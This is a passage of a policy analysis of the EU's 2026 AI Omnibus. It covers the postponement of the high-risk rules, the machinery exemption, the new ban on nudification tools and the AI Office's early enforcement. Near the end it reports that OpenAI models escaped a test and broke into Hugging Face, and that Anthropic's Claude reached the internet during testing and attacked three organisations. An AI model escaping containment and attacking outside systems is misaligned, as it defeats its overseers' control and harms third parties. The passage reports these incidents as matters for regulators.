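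As rapporteur, however, McNamara had to negotiate for Parliament, so he entered the trilogues with a mandate whose likely effect he had just criticised in public. Caroli attributes the mandate to a bargain in which the left of Parliament used its leverage to get the ban on nudification tools and let the right pursue industry's demands, expecting the Commission and the member states to block those demands. McNamara is a liberal, but his comments after the committee vote fit this account. He welcomed a compromise that "at least the centrist parties" could accept and singled out the ban, while Kokalari spoke of removing overlaps and said that Europe should not "punish companies who introduce innovative AI features in safe products".

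The attempt to postpone the high-risk rules nearly failed. On 28 April, in the second and last scheduled session, negotiators talked for 12 hours without reaching a deal, according to The Next Web's *EU and Parliament fail to agree on AI Act changes* (2026). Casovan reports that Parliament pushed hard for the exemption but the Council and the Commission would not support it. Without an agreement, the high-risk rules would have applied in August with no standards in place, so each week of deadlock put more pressure on the side that wanted to keep the Act intact.

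The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, took industry's side and lobbied the Commission and other governments directly, and France and Italy backed his position, according to Caroli. The negotiators reached a deal at 4.30 a.m. on 7 May. It removed machinery, one of the twelve sectors, from the Act's ordinary high-risk regime.

### What happens to machinery

The AI Act's first annex lists product laws in two sections. The full high-risk rules apply to AI in products covered by Section A, while only a few of the Act's provisions apply to AI in products covered by Section B. The AI Omnibus moved the machinery regulation from Section A to Section B. In return, the Commission must add the Act's high-risk requirements to the machinery regulation through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under powers granted by the legislators. The delegated acts should apply by 2 August 2028, according to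 *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the new law. Until then, manufacturers may rely on the standards written for the AI Act.

Trade unionists object that this leaves workers' protection uncertain. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) describe a hypothetical forklift truck whose AI fails to recognise a person and doesn't apply the emergency brake. The truck keeps no record that would show why. They argue that a standard cannot create a protection that the law does not guarantee.

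The wait until August 2028 for high-risk rules applies to other regulated products as well as machinery. Toys and medical devices will then fall under the Act automatically, but the protection for machinery depends on the Commission finishing its delegated acts on time. The Commission's record with the Act's other deadlines gives some reason for concern.

AlgorithmWatch's analysis raises a different problem. AI in machinery can set the pace of work, allocate tasks and monitor staff, but machinery law was designed to prevent physical injury. In its account of the deal, Parliament promises an "equivalent level of health and safety" but does not mention fundamental rights, which were the particular responsibility of McNamara's committee.

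The law also narrowed the meaning of "safety component", the term that decides whether AI in a product counts as high-risk. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, a function that only assists the user or improves performance no longer qualifies automatically, provided that its failure would not endanger anyone. The forklift's brake should still qualify, but Ståhl and Romani fear that any further narrowing could exclude it.

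### The final votes and the two co-rapporteurs

The committees endorsed the deal on 2 June by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026). The plenary approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Compared with the March vote, support had fallen by 146 and abstentions had risen by 151, while opposition had barely grown. Caroli wrote after the deal that it left both civil society and industry frustrated, so members could have abstained for opposite reasons.

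The Council approved the law on 29 June, and it came into force on 27 July, three days after publication, according to CMS's *The EU's Digital Omnibus* (2026). It took effect six days before the old deadline. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives its formal date as 8 July.

Kokalari and McNamara wrote the same report and supported the same dates, but they described the result differently. The European Parliament quotes Kokalari as telling entrepreneurs and engineers in the plenary debate that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act" and cutting red tape. McNamara said that the bill was about legal certainty and had extended "certain timelines while preserving the AI Act's architecture". He called the machinery exemption "a limited change". McNamara had begun the year by warning about haste, but after the May deal Kokalari was proud of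 the pace, saying that "politics can move just as quickly as technology", according to the European Parliament's announcement.

His description fits the final law better. Caroli judged that the core requirements had not changed in substance, and most of the Act's remaining provisions began to apply on 2 August 2026 as planned. But the Council deserves much of the credit for preserving the Act's structure, because it resisted the mandate that McNamara was there to defend. If Parliament had got everything it asked for, his warning about deregulation would have applied to the final law.

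The bill also fell short of his second test. Roccia's *A view from Brussels* describes the time pressure as partly self-inflicted and compares it with the rush to finish the original Act before the 2024 elections. AlgorithmWatch's joint analysis criticises weak evidence and too little consultation, including for the new bans, because the Act already has a procedure for reviewing prohibited practices. McNamara could not make the Commission produce an impact assessment, but he could have made a better case for his own additions by insisting on one.

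### Whether the extra time will help

Vera Lúcia Raposo, writing in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), criticises the law from the opposite direction to the civil society groups. She thinks that the Act asks too much of companies and that the Omnibus only postponed the problems, which she attributes to the Act's design. The standards are meant to work across very different fields, so one that suits healthcare may be almost useless for policing. Few bodies are qualified to assess a product under several laws at once. A provider that could not comply in 2026 for lack of a standard may still lack it at the new deadline.

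Progress since then supports the last point. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, about fourteen months before the Annex III rules apply. The others were still in development, according to Marcelin. Raposo's argument about design is harder to accept as a criticism of the delay. Legislators could hardly have redesigned the high-risk rules in eight months without an impact assessment, and Hallensleben had warned that structural changes would set the standards back.

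Because the dates are fixed, the rules will now apply whether or not the remaining standards are ready. If the standards are not ready, companies will have the same argument for a postponement that McNamara accepted in 2026, and a precedent to cite. AlgorithmWatch's joint analysis predicts effects beyond the AI Act. It argues that if legislators reopen a new law before it applies, powerful companies can treat its implementation as a second chance to weaken the rules they dislike.

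## The ban on nudification tools and enforcement in 2026

The AI Omnibus mostly postponed or lightened duties, but it also added a ban that the Commission had not proposed. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has prohibited nudification tools, which are AI systems that make intimate images of identifiable people without their consent.

The immediate cause was Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network X. In the winter of 2025–26, users had it alter ordinary photographs of women to make them appear undressed, and the images circulated there. On 15 January 2026, the day he became rapporteur, McNamara said in a statement carried by The Clare Echo that "recent controversy" over such tools showed a need for regulation. He did not name Grok but almost certainly meant it. He promised only to explore whether the Act should explicitly list the practice as prohibited.

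By spring, McNamara was claiming credit for the ban. "I fought to put this in," he writes in his eolas article. He also shares the credit, saying that Parliament found common ground from left to right and that the Council had put a similar ban, in different words, into its own mandate. The Council adopted that mandate before Parliament's committees voted, so the governments were not simply following Parliament. According to Caroli's account of the negotiations, the left of Parliament also played a large part in securing the ban.

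McNamara claimed more of the credit in December, saying "I made sure this issue was brought into the AI Act Omnibus," according to Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push*. The January statement shows that he raised the idea early, but not that it would have failed without him.

### What the law prohibits

The ban covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. The conditions differ for companies that supply a system and companies that use it (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

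A provider breaks the law by selling a system intended for making such material. It also breaks the law if its system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the material without significant technical changes, and lacks reasonable safeguards. This second condition covers general image generators such as Grok. A deployer, the Act's term for a person or organisation that uses a system, breaks the law only by using it for the purpose of making the material.

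The law's preamble, in the Official Journal of the European Union, gives examples of safeguards, including training a model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. Safeguards are sufficient if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The ban does not cover cartoonish images or edits that do not expose more of a person, such as changing a picture's background.

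Verifying consent falls mainly to providers whose systems are meant for making intimate images. The preamble says they should distribute these systems with a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted. It does not explain how a website can tell that the person giving consent is the person in the photograph. The Commission's guidelines on the ban might help, but they are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027. McNamara had accepted missing guidance as a reason to postpone the high-risk rules. Treating the ban differently is defensible, because it requires far less preparation and the tools were already doing harm.

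The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Jarovsky notes that for small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower. A nudification service with a turnover of €1 million could therefore be fined at most €70,000, a much weaker deterrent than €35 million.

Nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU on 3 December, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge a ban, but the division of enforcement gives some cause for concern. The AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and those embedded in the largest online platforms, so it is responsible for a tool like Grok. Most independent websites fall to national authorities, which many countries were late in setting up.

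The Brussels Times' *European Parliament pressures EU states to enforce ban on 'nudifier' apps* (2026) reports that Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, urged governments in October to enforce the coming ban and told MEPs that deepfake pornography sites had targeted 60 of them, mostly women.

### Whether the AI Act was the right vehicle

McNamara writes that some people in the negotiations wanted to wait and leave the matter to other legislation. He responds, "As legislators, it is our job to legislate." He argues that the original Act's drafters had not anticipated the harm, and that passing the problem to "another institution, another process, another day" has consequences for real people.

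This is a good answer to the call to wait, but it does not show that the AI Act was the right law to amend. That objection also had some support among governments, and a Council of the EU paper of member states' comments (2026) records a warning against duplicating EU laws that already regulate such content. A 2024 directive on violence against women requires countries to criminalise publishing sexual deepfakes, and the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to reduce the risks they create. Because of this overlap, the Omnibus includes a reminder to governments not to punish the same conduct twice.

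A stronger defence is that these laws apply at different points. The directive covers people who publish an image, and the Digital Services Act covers services that spread it, but neither bans the sale of the tool. Virkkunen made roughly this case on the day the ban took effect, saying that removing content after the harm is done "is not nearly enough", according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

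The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A teenager who uses a nudification tool on a classmate's photograph is therefore probably outside the ban on use, although the company that supplied the tool is not. In December McNamara said that "those deliberately using AI to create these images must be prohibited" from doing so. For many of these users, that prohibition has to come from criminal law rather than the AI Act.

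The Commission's first step also relied on another law, the Digital Services Act, which it used on 2 December to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps from spreading. Those who preferred other legislation correctly expected much of the practical work to happen under those laws, although they were wrong to think them sufficient.

### Whether the Act can keep up with new models

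In spring 2026 McNamara also argued that the EU would not need an entirely new AI law soon, because delegated acts could update the existing law's definitions. Parliament and the Council can block such acts but not rewrite them. Under the EU treaties, delegated acts can change only the non-essential elements of a law.

The AI Act gives the Commission some useful powers of this kind. The Commission can add uses to the high-risk list in Annex III if they fall within areas already listed, and it can change the thresholds for classifying general-purpose models as posing systemic risk. The Omnibus added others, such as the power to limit duties that a product law already covers equally well.

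None of these powers extends to the Act's general definitions, so Parliament and the Council had to amend the Act to narrow the meaning of "safety component". The Commission must keep the list of prohibited practices under review, but only legislators can add to it, so the nudification ban needed the Omnibus. McNamara's proudest achievement is therefore a counterexample to his argument about delegated acts. His conclusion is stronger than his reasoning, since legislators added the ban by amending the existing law and did not need a new one.

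Other members were more worried. On 6 May the internal market committee debated the cybersecurity risks of Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities. Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models* reports that members called for urgent action. Anna Stürgkh, from McNamara's group, warned of large-scale attacks on hospitals and banks and asked for "clear rules". José Cepeda, a Spanish Socialist, pointed out that the Act does not cover military systems. Leila Chaibi of The Left doubted that EU rules could deal with open-source models that developers, including Chinese ones, might produce within six to twelve months.

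The Commission replied that the framework was "designed to be future-proof" and now needed proper implementation. Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, pointed to the powers the office would gain in August. Agence Europe does not quote McNamara. He belongs to a different committee, and his negotiations on the Omnibus ended early the next morning.

Delegated acts would do little about most of these complaints. They cannot bring military AI under the Act, and they do not give Europe the means to defend its hospitals. An outdated definition was not the main problem with Mythos either, because a model that capable almost certainly meets the existing test for systemic risk. Once it is on the EU market, its provider must therefore assess and reduce the dangers, but in May the Commission still had no power to enforce that duty.

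### The AI Office's powers and first cases

The AI Office's powers to demand documents, evaluate models and fine providers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can also require a provider to reduce a risk and, in the most serious cases, to restrict a model's availability or withdraw or recall the model. Lawfare explains that the Commission can accept a provider's promises and make them legally binding, which could settle a case without a fine.

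The Office has few people for this work. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that it had 145 staff in July, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in AI safety. The Commission proposed 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI told Soares that the Office should focus on the few companies with the most capable models.

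McNamara has praised the Omnibus for creating a "reinforced AI Office". The law strengthened the office's powers more than its resources, because it gave the office more systems to supervise but included only a general instruction to the Commission to provide adequate staff. The budget is one of the few ways Parliament can address this directly.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models that pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web, reports that the requests went to more than 30 providers. Some dealt with safety and others with copyright and transparency, particularly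 at companies that had not published summaries of their training material. In Delhi, McNamara had complained about this kind of secrecy.

The more difficult cases involve OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In September a Commission spokesman said it was "high time" for providers to get their models under control and that the Commission could even recall the models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

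In October Virkkunen told an international AI summit in Dublin that the AI Office had sent both companies requests for information. The Office considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission later asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been and how the companies had changed their safety practices.

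By 6 December the Commission had not announced a formal investigation or a fine in either case. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that proceedings could open in December or January, while the Commission said only that it was assessing the replies. Four months is not slow for a new regulator, but the Office has so far used only its mildest powers.

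The Act's research exemption is the legal difficulty, because both incidents happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The distinction McNamara drew in New Hampshire between public deployment and private labs would favour the companies.

McNamara has made no known public comment on these cases, and no known speech or written question of his addresses Mythos or the AI Office's staffing. He may have raised them in the working group, which meets mostly in private. Benifei has been more outspoken. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, he complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company's blog and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. Uuk names two members of Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper,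 who joined campaigners and researchers in writing to EU leaders in November to ask for full enforcement.

### Ireland's presidency and talks with China

Ireland took over the Council's rotating presidency on 1 July 2026, which put it in charge of negotiations among governments. McNamara's main public intervention that summer came a day later. His article for The Parliament Magazine, *Ireland's digital moment* (McNamara, 2026), urged his own country to put citizens ahead of large technology companies.

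He was concerned about the other half of the Commission's digital package, which would change the GDPR and several laws on data and cybersecurity. He wrote that some of the changes were real simplification but others needed more scrutiny than a fast-track process allows. Most of the largest technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, and the Irish data protection authority supervises many of them. He called this closeness an asset that also obliged Ireland to show it was not serving "whichever Big Tech executive happened to visit Dublin most recently".

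This was a pointed remark from an Irish politician, given how much Ireland depends on these companies. But he did not say which changes Ireland should resist, so it is hard to tell whether the government followed his advice. The Council agreed its position on the data bill on 21 October. The next day, the Maltese Socialist Alex Agius Saliba criticised proposals to make it easier to train AI on personal data. In his article, McNamara also welcomed the plan for the Dublin summit as "the right ambition", but no remarks he made at the event have been found.

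Agius Saliba was speaking in a plenary debate on global AI governance, in which McNamara also took part. "We have to start talking to people that we don't agree with," McNamara said, "and that means talking to China." Soares reports that McNamara also wanted talks with "sometimes allies in the United States". A year earlier he had described American pressure as an obstacle to European regulation, and he now treated the United States as a necessary partner in any wider agreement.

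Other speakers were more specific about what to negotiate. Sergey Lagodinsky proposed a binding "AI restraint treaty" modelled on arms control. Axel Voss wanted an inspection regime like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, with compulsory tests before systems reach the market. Kokalari, McNamara's co-rapporteur, put more emphasis on European companies catching up, and said Europe must lead in developing AI if it wants to shape the global rules. In his quoted remarks, McNamara named the countries Europe should talk to, but not what it should ask of them or offer in return.
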